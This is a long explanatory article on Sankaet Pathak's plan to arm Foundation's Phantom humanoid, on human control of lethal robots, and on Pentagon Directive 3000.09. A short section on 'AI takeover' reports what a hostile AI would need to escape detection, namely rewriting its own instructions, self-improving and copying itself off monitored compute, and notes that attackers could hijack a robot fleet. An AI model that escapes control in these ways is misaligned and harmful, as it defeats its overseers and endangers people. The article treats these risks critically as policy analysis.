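# Sankaet Pathak's plan for autonomous humanoid robots in combat, and the debate over machines that decide to kill

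## What Sankaet Pathak said, and the terms of the debate

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some navies already come close to this with ship-based guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Governments have debated at the United Nations for over a decade whether a treaty should ban or limit such weapons. A humanoid robot has two arms and two legs and can move through places and handle tools designed for people. Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the San Francisco company Foundation Future Industries (Foundation), plans to arm the company's humanoid, Phantom, and let it decide more for itself over time.

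### The July 2026 statements

Ian Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* (2026) introduced the plan to general readers. The Washington Post first published the article on 20 July under the headline "Silicon Valley is embracing armed robots. Washington is making room." Duncan described Pathak's plan alongside the Trump administration's push to use AI in military operations, and reported objections from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Pope Leo XIV, human rights groups and many roboticists.

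Duncan wrote that Pathak foresees weapons that act on their own, including robots "making quick decisions" in battle. He also wrote that Pathak envisions "tapering the level of human involvement" where speed matters, and gave the example of a robot that has under a minute to act but could save lives. Both sentences are Duncan's paraphrase, so they may not convey exactly what Pathak proposed. Pathak's direct quotes are about principle. He said of other robot makers' pledge not to arm their machines, "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it." He said of limits in general that nobody reaches a peaceful and prosperous world by "getting bogged down by arbitrary lines you draw".

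The paraphrase doesn't specify whether a robot with fifty seconds to save lives would be facing an incoming drone or a man with a rifle. Militaries already let machines fire automatically at missiles, and Duncan's article discusses those systems in its next paragraph. Letting a humanoid fire automatically at a person would be a much bigger step.

Pathak also spoke to Euronews that month. According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which summarizes the interview, he expects to begin testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year". He argued that humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision, since a bomb destroys more cheaply, and he saw no reason to treat them differently from armed drones or unmanned ground vehicles. In Gizmodo's *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*, which quotes the same interview, he attributes the comparison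 with the Terminator films to a "psychological reaction". He gave WIRED a shorter timetable. "We have some kinetic things we're exploring," he said, meaning weapons, and he expected to unveil something within a couple of months. His position on how much the armed robot would decide for itself has changed.

### How the position moved

In early 2025 Pathak described defence mainly as dull work. He told Asplund, in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, that he had at first wanted to build only for the military, because it seemed the best place for robots to learn to build cities on other planets. The Defense Department's first requests, however, were for maintenance and logistics.

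Later that year, in NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* (October 2025 at the latest), Pathak predicted that warfare in the air, on land and at sea "would be autonomous". He described less autonomy for his own robots, with AI flagging targets, charting paths and calculating trajectories, and humans making the final decision on using a weapon.

Pathak stated that earlier position most clearly on a podcast around Thanksgiving 2025. In *Terminator?*, the host, Koetsier, asked whether an armed Phantom would be fully autonomous or have a human "rider" in virtual reality. Pathak compared it to today's drones: "They are autonomous on how, but not on what." The machine would work out how to move and manoeuvre. "Where to shoot, where to go — not autonomous," he said. The transcript is machine-made, but the contrast is unlikely to be a transcription error. He also said that a robot entering a building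 ahead of the troops must be "first body in and deadly", because enemies will not expose themselves to a docile one. Alleyne (2025), in *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*, reported the same two points that December, apparently from the same interview, so the article adds little independent evidence.

The company maintained this position into the spring. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026), a reprint of TIME magazine's March cover story, reports that Foundation insisted Phantom would engage targets only with human approval.

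In May 2026, The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported an exception, drawing on an interview with the business channel CNBC. Pathak said that some armed uses would keep human confirmation, but that the robots would need to make fully autonomous decisions in certain time-critical situations. In June he told the BBC, in an interview that Hiru News republished, that humans should be "in the loop" and approve any lethal force before the system acts. He then made exceptions for cases where firing autonomously might be necessary to avoid a catastrophic outcome, and said that human authorisation mattered less in some other scenarios. Duncan's under-a-minute example followed in July.

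All three versions of the exception are reporters' paraphrases, but three news organisations reported one, so a single reporter's misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it. The versions differ in how broad the exception is. "Time-critical" could describe most of a firefight, while "catastrophic" suggests something rare. Saving lives within a minute falls somewhere in between, depending on whose lives and how certain the robot's assessment is. None of these accounts explains who would decide in advance which situations qualify.

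Part of the change in Pathak's position may also reflect different time frames. In 2025 he was talking about the first pilot programs, and he already expected autonomous warfare in the long run. He also still expects humans to make the decisions in some uses. In August 2026 he told Picasso (2026), in *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, that Foundation would arm robots for the US border if the government asked, but that "They will detect and then flag and then a human would decide". He did not expect the robots to make enforcement decisions on their own in the near future.

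### Foundation and its political ties

Pathak started Foundation in April 2024 with Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. Sethi runs Tribe Capital, the investment firm that led Foundation's first funding round. LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps and had co-founded another robotics company. Pathak's previous business, Synapse, supplied banking services to other firms. It filed for bankruptcy in 2024 with tens of millions of dollars in consumer deposits unaccounted for. Semafor reported in April 2026 that creditors and users were still fighting for their money.

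In June 2024, CNBC reported that the new company, Foundation, was telling potential investors that General Motors had committed to invest and placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied both claims. LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" that the marketing materials existed.

Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. In Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, he said he invested because of the pressure to surpass China. Foundation says it holds $24 million in Pentagon research contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called this "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". In response, a company spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump had been an investor before he became an adviser, and that he and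 the company both want to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Particle News reported that the White House press secretary has said the investments by the president's sons create no conflict of interest.

Neither answer addresses whether the connection helped Foundation win work. When WIRED asked for details of the contracts, Foundation described two that it had inherited by buying a smaller company, Boardwalk Robotics, and three that came through a Florida research institute. WIRED found no sign that Foundation had secured new government money on its own. That is awkward for a company that advertises a Pentagon deal, but it also makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon created the whole $24 million as a favour. There is still a wider conflict of interest, because a president's son has a financial stake in a company that wants to sell weapons to his father's government.

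By autumn 2026 Foundation was short of cash. Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026) relayed CNBC's findings that the company missed its 30 October payroll and had still not paid its employees by 14 November. Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company in 2024, and people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the money went towards a home. Employees also lost health benefits, according to IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026). In a December press release, Foundation Future Industries stated that it had dismissed LeBlanc for cause on 25 November after an internal investigation, that a legal dispute is under way, and that the board stands behind Pathak. The release gives only the company's side of the dispute. LeBlanc's departure leaves the company without the founder whose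 more than 300 combat missions had given its military pitch much of its credibility.

### Who decides to fire

Pathak often cites building entry, where the first soldier through the door takes the greatest risk. The example is also a fair test of the terms used in the debate. Suppose an armed Phantom enters a house at night, and nobody outside knows who is inside. Three people are in the back room. One is holding something long and dark, one is sitting against the wall, and one has started walking towards the robot.

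Under remote control, a person at a distance moves the robot, for instance with a headset and hand controllers. The operator looks through the robot's cameras, judges whether a long object is a rifle or a broom, and decides whether to shoot. The robot does little on its own except keep its balance. Pathak calculated for Asplund that 10,000 factory robots run only by remote control would need 30,000 operators, one per robot for each of three shifts. The robots would also need a working radio link, and Russian jamming in Ukraine has at times made remote control useless.

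When there is a "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack before it happens. Phantom finds its own way to the back room, marks the figure with the long object as a likely fighter, and waits for an answer. If none comes, it does not fire. This makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, which may find, track and steer towards targets by itself but attacks only those a human has selected. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the person looks. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which is known as automation bias, so a person who has approved forty correct suggestions may not study the next one.

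With human supervision, or "human on the loop", Phantom classifies the object as a rifle and fires unless the person watching stops it. A supervisor with half a minute might notice that it is a broom, but if the robot shoots two seconds after entering the room, the supervisor can do little except prevent the next shot.

Under full autonomy, nobody is watching the robot, or the link has dropped. A commander chose the house and sent the robot in, perhaps with instructions about whom to look for, but the software determines whether it attacks anyone inside. A supervised robot is also an autonomous weapon by the definition at the start of this section, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the phrase "there is a human on the loop" can suggest more control than the human has.

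Pathak's 2025 formula, autonomous on how and not on what, is consistent with a person approving each attack. The robot moves by itself, and a person decides where it shoots. The 2026 exceptions put Phantom under human supervision or full autonomy in the cases they cover. A robot that may fire on its own judgement in one house out of a hundred has to carry the means to do so into all hundred, and either its software or a person's setting has to identify the house where it may.

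Governments and campaigners disagree about how much human involvement to demand, and Duncan observed that the dispute often depends on words like "appropriate" and "meaningful". Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human to approve each attack, although the TIME story and The Next Web both described the Pentagon's rules as if they did. The Red Cross, campaigners and many states want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", which is a stricter standard, but they have not agreed on what such control in the back room would involve.

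### Three duties under the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that bind fighters. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or humanoid robots, so the general rules apply. Much of the argument about Phantom depends on three of them.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. In the back room, it permits shooting an enemy soldier holding a rifle and forbids shooting a resident holding a broom. It also protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so recognising a weapon is not enough to decide whether someone may be shot.

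Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Even if the rifle is real, a grenade that would also kill the two other people may be unlawful, depending on how much military gain would come from stopping that one rifleman at that moment. The law has no formula for comparing the harm with the gain.

Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. They can include looking a second time, choosing a less destructive weapon, warning people inside a building when circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if an object that looked like a weapon turns out to be a broom.

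## The case for armed humanoids that act on their own

Pathak, LeBlanc and other like-minded founders have given several reasons for building armed humanoids. Some are reasons to arm a robot, while others are reasons to let its software choose whom to shoot, which is harder to justify. Pathak tends to conflate the two kinds in interviews, so it helps to ask whether each argument would apply equally to a robot under remote control.

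### The first one through the door

LeBlanc's main argument was about casualties. He told TIME, in the story that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, that there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". Pathak makes the same point about buildings. Defenders know which doorway an attacker has to use, while the attacker knows little about what is behind it. A roboticist familiar with Foundation, who spoke to WIRED anonymously, said that soldiers still die at "that first entry through a door". The roboticist's example was Fallujah, where several thousand insurgents hid among 10,000 buildings and US troops went from house to house. (The roboticist placed this in the first Gulf War, but the battles for Fallujah took place in 2004, during the Iraq War.)

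The argument assumes that somebody has to go in, that whoever goes first takes most of the risk, and that a robot could do the job well enough to spare the soldiers behind it. It also assumes, as few people dispute, that losing a robot is better than losing a soldier. "Courage comes in limited supply," Pathak said in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*.

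An unarmed robot could also go first. Foundation planned to train Phantoms on a Marine Corps course to put explosives on doors, which would keep soldiers away from the entrance without giving the robot a gun. Pathak argues that the robot should be armed because enemies won't reveal themselves to a harmless machine. Even if he is right, a soldier outside could aim and fire the weapon using a headset and be just as safe as if the robot fired by itself.

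### Precision, compared with a bomb

Pathak described current practice to Business Insider as "brute force", in which an army either risks its soldiers or destroys a whole building to kill one person. He wants "surgical" operations instead, such as going in and bringing a target out. According to *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026), he told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that humanoids could walk into a building and go straight to the target "instead of dropping a bomb". He was talking about future robots that can reason and adapt, which Phantom can't yet do well enough for such a mission.

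The law of war gives this argument some support, because it requires attackers to consider less destructive ways of reaching the same military goal. In the back room described earlier, a bomb would kill all three people, while a robot with a rifle might kill only the one holding a weapon. Even a robot that sometimes shot the wrong person would kill fewer people than the bomb.

But how good that looks depends on what the commander would otherwise have done. If the alternative was a bomb, a fairly clumsy robot could still save lives. If it was a squad of trained soldiers, the robot has to match their judgement. And if the commander would have left the house alone, every death the robot causes is an additional one.

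Pathak told the BBC, in the interview that Hiru News republished, that autonomous robots on the ground can be more precise than autonomous strikes from the air. That may well be true, but it compares two kinds of autonomous weapon and isn't evidence that either chooses targets better than a person would. A remotely controlled robot would be just as precise, or more so if its operator judges people better than the software does.

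### Why a human shape

Foundation says the robot needs arms and legs because buildings, weapons and vehicles are designed for the human body. Protection and precision don't explain the humanoid shape, since a small tracked vehicle can also carry a gun through a door. But stairs stop many wheeled machines, and a closed door stops a machine that can't turn a handle. LeBlanc wanted Phantom to use "any kind of weapon that a human can", so that the army could keep its existing machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees instead of buying robot versions. He also thought humanoids could reach low bunkers that drones can't enter, and that their humanlike heat signature might confuse enemy surveillance.

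The human shape is also meant to make the robots versatile. Pathak told Miller (2025), in *Ultimate Warrior?*, that the general principle was for the robots "to do anything humans do", from refuelling aircraft to breaching barriers. One model could then replace many specialised machines. This versatility depends on software. Pathak told the research firm Sacra that most successful robots of the last decade were "very dumb" and needed people to arrange their surroundings for them. Before 2022, he said, there was no path to "end-to-end policies", programs that learn to turn what a robot senses directly into movements.

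There are good reasons to doubt that the bet will pay off in combat. Parakilas (2026) pointed out in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler, cheaper and lower to the ground. That may make them harder to destroy. Dean Fankhauser of the robotics advisory firm Robozaps told the BBC that four-legged robots cross terrain faster and more efficiently than humanoids. The strongest case for a humanoid is therefore limited to places with stairs, ladders and closed doors, and to equipment that would cost too much to adapt. Pathak accepts part of this, since he told Euronews that he doesn't expect humanoids to replace drones.

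### Comparisons with drones and land mines

Pathak's view that humanoids should be treated like armed drones and unmanned ground vehicles rests on consistency. A government that accepts a missile fired from a remotely piloted aircraft can't easily object to a bullet fired by a remotely operated Phantom. In both cases an operator kills someone from a distance, so anyone who thinks the human shape makes a moral difference has to explain why.

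This is a good defence of arming a humanoid, but a much weaker defence of autonomy, because a person normally approves a drone's attack. Pathak drew the same conclusion, telling Business Insider in spring 2026 that a human has to "really sign off" before a robot shoots a gun, as already happens with drones.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, has defended weapons that work without human intervention by comparing them with land mines. He told 60 Minutes that a country gains "no moral high ground" by building land mines instead of smarter weapons. A land mine explodes under a soldier or a child, and nobody makes a decision at that moment. A weapon that could usually tell them apart would be an improvement. But most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty because mines can't make that distinction, so being better than a land mine is a low standard for a new weapon.

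### When a person is too slow

One reason for autonomy itself is speed. Pathak said a person should approve a shot, but Business Insider quoted him making an exception for "an anti-drone gun or the Iron Dome", Israel's system for shooting down rockets. He said those "cannot wait for human reaction times" because the alternative is certain death.

The Iron Dome example is persuasive because an attack is already under way, people will probably die if nothing stops it, and a person may be too slow to respond. A mistaken shot also usually wastes only an interceptor, because the system aims at objects in the air. A humanoid that shoots at people could meet the first three conditions, but its mistaken shots could kill someone.

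Some invented numbers show how the argument could still work and what it depends on. Suppose Phantom enters 100 rooms like the one described earlier, with a soldier close behind. In each room, the software correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance that the long object is a rifle. A person needs five seconds to answer, during which a real gunman would kill the soldier half the time.

- If the robot fires at once, it kills 10 people who were holding something harmless.
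- If it waits, gunmen kill 45 soldiers, which is half of 90.

On a simple count of soldiers and harmless people killed, firing at once is much better. Now suppose the software is overconfident, and only half the objects are rifles. Firing at once kills 50 harmless people, while waiting costs 25 soldiers. The robot is just as fast in both cases, but speed only helps if it is right often enough. (The law of war doesn't let an attacker settle the matter by counting in this way, but the count shows why people find the argument attractive.)

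Finally, suppose the soldier stays outside until the room is safe. Waiting then means losing 45 robots at most, or 25 with the overconfident software, and no soldiers. This is a problem for Pathak's favourite example. An army sends a robot in first because it can accept losing the robot, so it can also accept the risk of having the robot wait for an answer. Speed is a reason to fire without approval only when someone else is in immediate danger, such as a hostage or a soldier who is already inside. Duncan's example of a robot with under a minute to save lives might be such a case. The later section "Does speed require taking the human out of the decision?" discusses how often such cases arise and whether a person would really be too slow.

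Pathak has also linked this argument to Isaac Asimov, the novelist whose work inspired Foundation's name. Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being, or to let one come to harm by failing to act. According to Duncan, Pathak concentrates on the second half. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, but a robot that shoots one person to save another breaks the first half, so the law as written doesn't support an armed robot.

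### When the link fails

A robot that needs a person's permission to fire also needs a working communications link. TIME reported that when jamming cuts off remote control, some Ukrainian drones with AI can attack Russian soldiers without a person in the loop. Concrete walls and basements also weaken radio signals, and Foundation wants to send Phantom into buildings. If every robot had to wait for approval, an enemy with a good jammer could stop all of them from firing at once, whereas robots that didn't need approval would keep fighting.

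Jamming may be a better argument for autonomy than speed, because an enemy can keep jamming for hours and the argument doesn't depend on a life-or-death decision within seconds. But a drone that loses contact in the last part of its flight can finish an attack on a tank its pilot already picked out, while a humanoid entering an unknown room would have to choose a new target itself. The humanoid could instead keep mapping the house without firing, or walk back to where it has a signal. Lost communications justify letting it choose a target only if those alternatives would be worse than the mistakes it might make.

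### Deterrence and very large numbers

Pathak hopes armed humanoids will prevent wars as well as fight them. He told the BBC he imagined hundreds of thousands of them as a ground force. On Koetsier's podcast he said that if the US military could demonstrate 100,000 working robots, "it would by and large end a lot of wars before they start". He compared this with nuclear weapons, which in his view have kept the United States and Russia from fighting each other directly. LeBlanc told TIME that giant robot armies would cancel out each other's advantage. He said battles between "droids" would become "an economic conflict", which he thought was for the better.

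Collin Otis, co-founder of the military AI company Scout AI, similarly expects "massive unmanned system on unmanned system warfare", followed by the surrender of the losing country, because no government would let machines loose on its own people. This would happen only if the loser gave up once its robots were gone, even if it still had soldiers. The robots would deter an enemy only if it believed that they worked and that their owner would use them. The section "Would armed robots deter war or make it more likely?" examines the evidence.

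The claim that rivals won't hold back has some support. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Chinese military was working towards humanoid robots for combat, according to Parakilas. That same month Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, called for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months. His challenge shows interest beyond one company in San Francisco, though Ukraine isn't a rival of the United States.

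Pathak warns about China but also welcomes the competition. "We want China to have humanoid robots," he told TIME, adding that a cold war was "genuinely a good thing" because it makes everyone innovate quickly. This fits the nuclear comparison, in which both sides need the weapon for the stalemate to hold, better than it fits the idea that America needs humanoids to stay ahead. He has also told WIRED, "I wish I could end wars, but I don't think I can." Perhaps he means that robots would prevent some wars and make the rest more precise, which would be a more modest claim.

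A force this large would also have to be affordable. The Next Web put the price of a Phantom MK-1 at roughly $150,000, so 100,000 robots would cost about $15 billion. Pathak told TIME that each robot would probably cost less than $20,000 once production reached half a million. At that price, half a million would cost less than $10 billion, but Foundation is nowhere near making that many.

Deterrence is a reason to have many armed robots, but it is a reason for autonomy only because remote control needs so many people. At Pathak's factory rate of three operators per robot, 100,000 robots would need 300,000 operators, about two-thirds the number of soldiers in the active-duty US Army. A robot army that large only makes sense if the robots do most things by themselves.

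The robots could do most things by themselves without choosing whom to kill. Suppose each of the 100,000 robots moves on its own and asks a person about a possible target once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. If the requests came in evenly, about 1,700 people could handle them at any one time, or 5,000 over three shifts. In a major battle each robot might ask every five minutes, which would require 20,000 people at a time. Real requests would bunch together, so both cases would need more. Scale is a strong argument for letting robots walk and navigate by themselves, but a weaker one for letting them choose targets, except in a very large battle.

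Some founders want to automate the whole sequence anyway. In a February 2026 test that TIME described, people at Scout AI gave its software the last known location of a blue enemy vehicle. Seven AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, then sent out ground and air vehicles that found and attacked it with no further human intervention. Colby Adcock, the company's other founder, said such agents were "way better and faster and smarter" than what they replace. But the test doesn't show that the agents could tell fighters from civilians, because people had already told the software to look for a blue vehicle.

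### Pathak's objection to "arbitrary lines"

Pathak told Assembly Magazine (*Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military*, 2025) that pretending there is no need to arm robots "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". He told the BBC that it was dangerous that more companies weren't following Foundation. He extends the same thought to limits in general when he complains about "arbitrary lines". A rule against autonomous fire might protect people in most situations but lead to deaths in the few where a human is too slow. If the purpose is to save lives, he can ask why anyone should follow the rule in those few. If China ignores the rule, following it may lead to American deaths without saving anyone else.

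This is a reasonable objection to a rule that nobody ever reconsiders, but a weaker one to having a rule at all. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is useful even though nothing special happens to a car at exactly that speed, because drivers misjudge what is safe and the police can check how fast they went. Soldiers and software also misjudge danger, so a requirement for human approval might prevent more wrongful deaths than it causes.

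Pathak also draws a line between ordinary shootings and his exceptions, so he can't consistently dismiss other people's limits just because they are limits. He has to show that his exceptions are the right ones and that a robot could recognise them.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

Long before Foundation existed, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a more direct argument for letting machines choose targets. He set it out in a 2007 report on research for the US Army, then in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and the article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would be perfect.

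Arkin began with how soldiers behave, citing a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that people who weren't fighting should be treated with dignity and respect.

He then listed ways a robot might do better. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can risk holding fire until it is more certain. It has no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Frightened people often see what they expect to see, and a well-designed machine might avoid that mistake. It could also combine information from more sensors, and record abuses by the humans fighting beside it. Arkin proposed a program called an "ethical governor", which would block any planned attack that broke the law of war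 or the mission's orders.

LeBlanc's argument overlaps with Arkin's. According to TIME's summary, LeBlanc holds that humanoids would show greater restraint and precision, without the stress that contributes to war crimes. Arkin was more cautious about timing, and later supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could meet the standard he had described.

If Arkin is right, an autonomous robot would be the better choice even when there is no emergency and a person has plenty of time to decide, because the robot would obey the law more reliably. Remote control would provide part of this benefit, since a remote operator isn't afraid of being shot, but the operator can still be tired, angry or prejudiced. The rest of the benefit depends on whether engineers can build a governor that can distinguish a rifle from a broom and a surrender from an attack.

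Arkin's argument also conflicts with the argument from speed. His robot behaves better than a soldier partly because it can wait. Pathak's exceptions are for a robot that has to fire within seconds, which leaves it less time to use that advantage.

### AI takeover and "AI terrorism"

Another fear is that AI systems might take control of armed robots and turn them against people. Pathak told WIRED that doomsday scenarios were "very, very overblown for humanoids". According to Politis's summary of his Euronews interview, he argues that an AI intent on destroying humanity would be far more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons. He also thinks such an AI is some way off, because it would have to rewrite its own instructions, improve itself and copy itself without relying on large computing clusters that people could detect. He put the industry "probably like three, four, maybe five hops away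 from that", meaning major technical steps, not years.

Pathak considers "AI terrorism" the more immediate danger. By this he means people using widely available AI models to launch cyberattacks, spread disinformation or put weapons on consumer drones. He mainly blames open-source models, which anyone can download and change.

He is probably right that a humanoid would be a poor first choice for a hostile AI, since drones are cheaper and faster and don't risk falling on stairs. But that only shows that other weapons might be worse. If several hundred thousand armed humanoids would be powerful enough to deter China, they would also be dangerous under the wrong control. The intruder could also be human. TIME raised the possibility that an enemy could use hidden weaknesses in the software to hijack a whole fleet and turn it against its owners. Greater autonomy could make that worse, because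 an intruder who changed the robots' instructions wouldn't need thousands of operators to carry them out.

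## The US government's position: machines may choose targets if commanders stay responsible

Foundation can build an armed Phantom, but the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, decides whether American troops may use one that picks its own targets. No US law specifically bans such a weapon. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter issued in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense and the Biden administration revised in January 2023. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

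### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon in the same way as the definition given earlier. It also counts weapons under human supervision as autonomous.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank isn't, because a soldier who orders a machine to destroy every tank of one model leaves the machine to find them and decide which ones to attack.

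Scout AI's February 2026 test shows how small the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. People gave the software the last known location of a blue enemy vehicle, and its agents found and attacked it. That vehicle was arguably an individual target, which would make the weapons semi-autonomous even though nobody intervened again. They would have been autonomous if the order had been to attack blue vehicles in general.

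Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, says the omission is deliberate and cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the UN explained that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less human attention than a rifle in an apartment block.

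The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. It sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. People still have to make decisions, but they can make them earlier. Engineers decide how the weapon recognises a target, senior officials decide whether the military may have it, and a commander decides where and when to switch it on.

The military has to show through testing that the weapon works in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and try to fool it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions from an operator.

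Testers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still letting the weapon do its job, but they don't have to show that it never attacks the wrong person. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. If officials accepted one wrongful shooting in every 1,000 rooms a robot enters, there would probably be none in 100 rooms, but about 100 in 100,000 rooms.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

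Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some weapons can skip both reviews and go through the ordinary approval process:

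- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by shooting at equipment such as missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by shooting at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

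None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that attacks people. The exemption for protecting bases and crews is relevant to Pathak's comparison with Iron Dome because it applies to "time-critical" attacks, the same term The Next Web used in reporting his exception. The Pentagon has already accepted that a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. Pathak would extend that reasoning to human targets, for which the directive still requires senior approval.

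In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any one of the officials involved. The directive doesn't define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under a waiver, the weapon must still meet the law of war, the general requirement for testing and the judgment standard, but the senior officials don't have to check that it does.

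Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the system is in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The directive's text shows only that an offensive, fully autonomous weapon would need approval or a waiver first. Just Security goes further and infers from it that the US military doesn't currently authorise any such weapon, and found no reports to the contrary.

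### How an armed Phantom would go through the process

Suppose the Army wants Phantom to search houses like the earlier one with three people in the back room. If the robot is unarmed and only maps the rooms, the directive doesn't apply. If the Army gives it a rifle, but an operator with a headset aims and fires every shot, the robot still chooses no targets. It needs a legal review, as new US weapons generally do, but not the approval of the three senior officials.

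If the Army then adds software that marks the figure with the long object and waits for the operator to select that figure as a target, Phantom becomes a semi-autonomous weapon but still needs no senior review. Once the operator does so, the directive allows the software to follow the figure, aim and choose when to fire.

That allows a delay between the human decision and the shot. The operator might select a man holding a rifle just before a concrete wall cuts the radio link. Ten seconds later, the man drops the rifle and raises his hands. If Phantom then fires, it kills a man who is surrendering, which the law of war forbids, even though a person approved the target and Phantom was a semi-autonomous weapon throughout. Good testing should catch this failure, but classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous doesn't by itself prevent it.

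Finally, the Army wants Phantom to choose whom to shoot. Foundation could do a lot of work before senior Pentagon officials had to approve it, because formal development usually begins only after a preliminary design review. The directive also doesn't count tests and experiments as fielding a weapon. The weapons tests that Pathak expects in 2027 could therefore come before either senior review, depending on how far the design has progressed.

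At the first review, the officials would check whether the design lets a commander set limits on Phantom, such as making it stop after 20 minutes or at the garden wall. They would also look at how the design accounts for the danger to the two other people in the room, whether hackers could tamper with the software, how the Army plans to test the robot and what the lawyers think so far.

The tests would then have to include opponents who know how the robot works. Fighters might hide their rifles under blankets, dress like the residents or leave a broom where it looks like a gun barrel. At the second review, the Army would have to show that commanders and operators can use the robot with appropriate judgment, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in a way nobody intended.

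Approval covers only the uses that the officials considered. If they approved Phantom for abandoned bunkers and a commander wanted to use it in family homes, the change of surroundings would probably be large enough to require a new review. A major change to the software or the kinds of target would also require one. But the number of robots isn't on the list of changes that require a new review, so an increase from 100 Phantoms to 100,000 wouldn't by itself require anyone to look at the error rate again.

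The directive treats Pathak's exceptions as autonomy. If Phantom normally waits for a person but may fire alone in a rare emergency, it has both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode, and it needs both reviews. The same applies if the Army first buys a remotely controlled Phantom and later adds autonomous fire through a software update. Under the current rules, the first exception requires senior approval, even though Pathak may think of human involvement as something to reduce gradually. Once officials had given that approval, nobody would have to approve individual shots, including the one at the person with the broom.

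### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. The order didn't change Directive 3000.09, but it was meant to stop suppliers from setting their own limits. A company that sells the Pentagon an AI model on those terms can't forbid its legal use in an autonomous weapon. The order led to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which a later section covers. It also makes the directive more important, because the law leaves the Pentagon a lot of freedom, which the Pentagon limits through the directive.

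On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The new version is supposed to "respect the chain of command" and fit a broader policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Trump didn't specify which barriers he considered unnecessary, or whether they included the senior reviews.

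Memorandum 11 also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". That is closer to human supervision than to human approval of each attack. The memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but in a passage about free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The relevant rules for a commander whose robot kills the wrong person are still the directive and the law of war.

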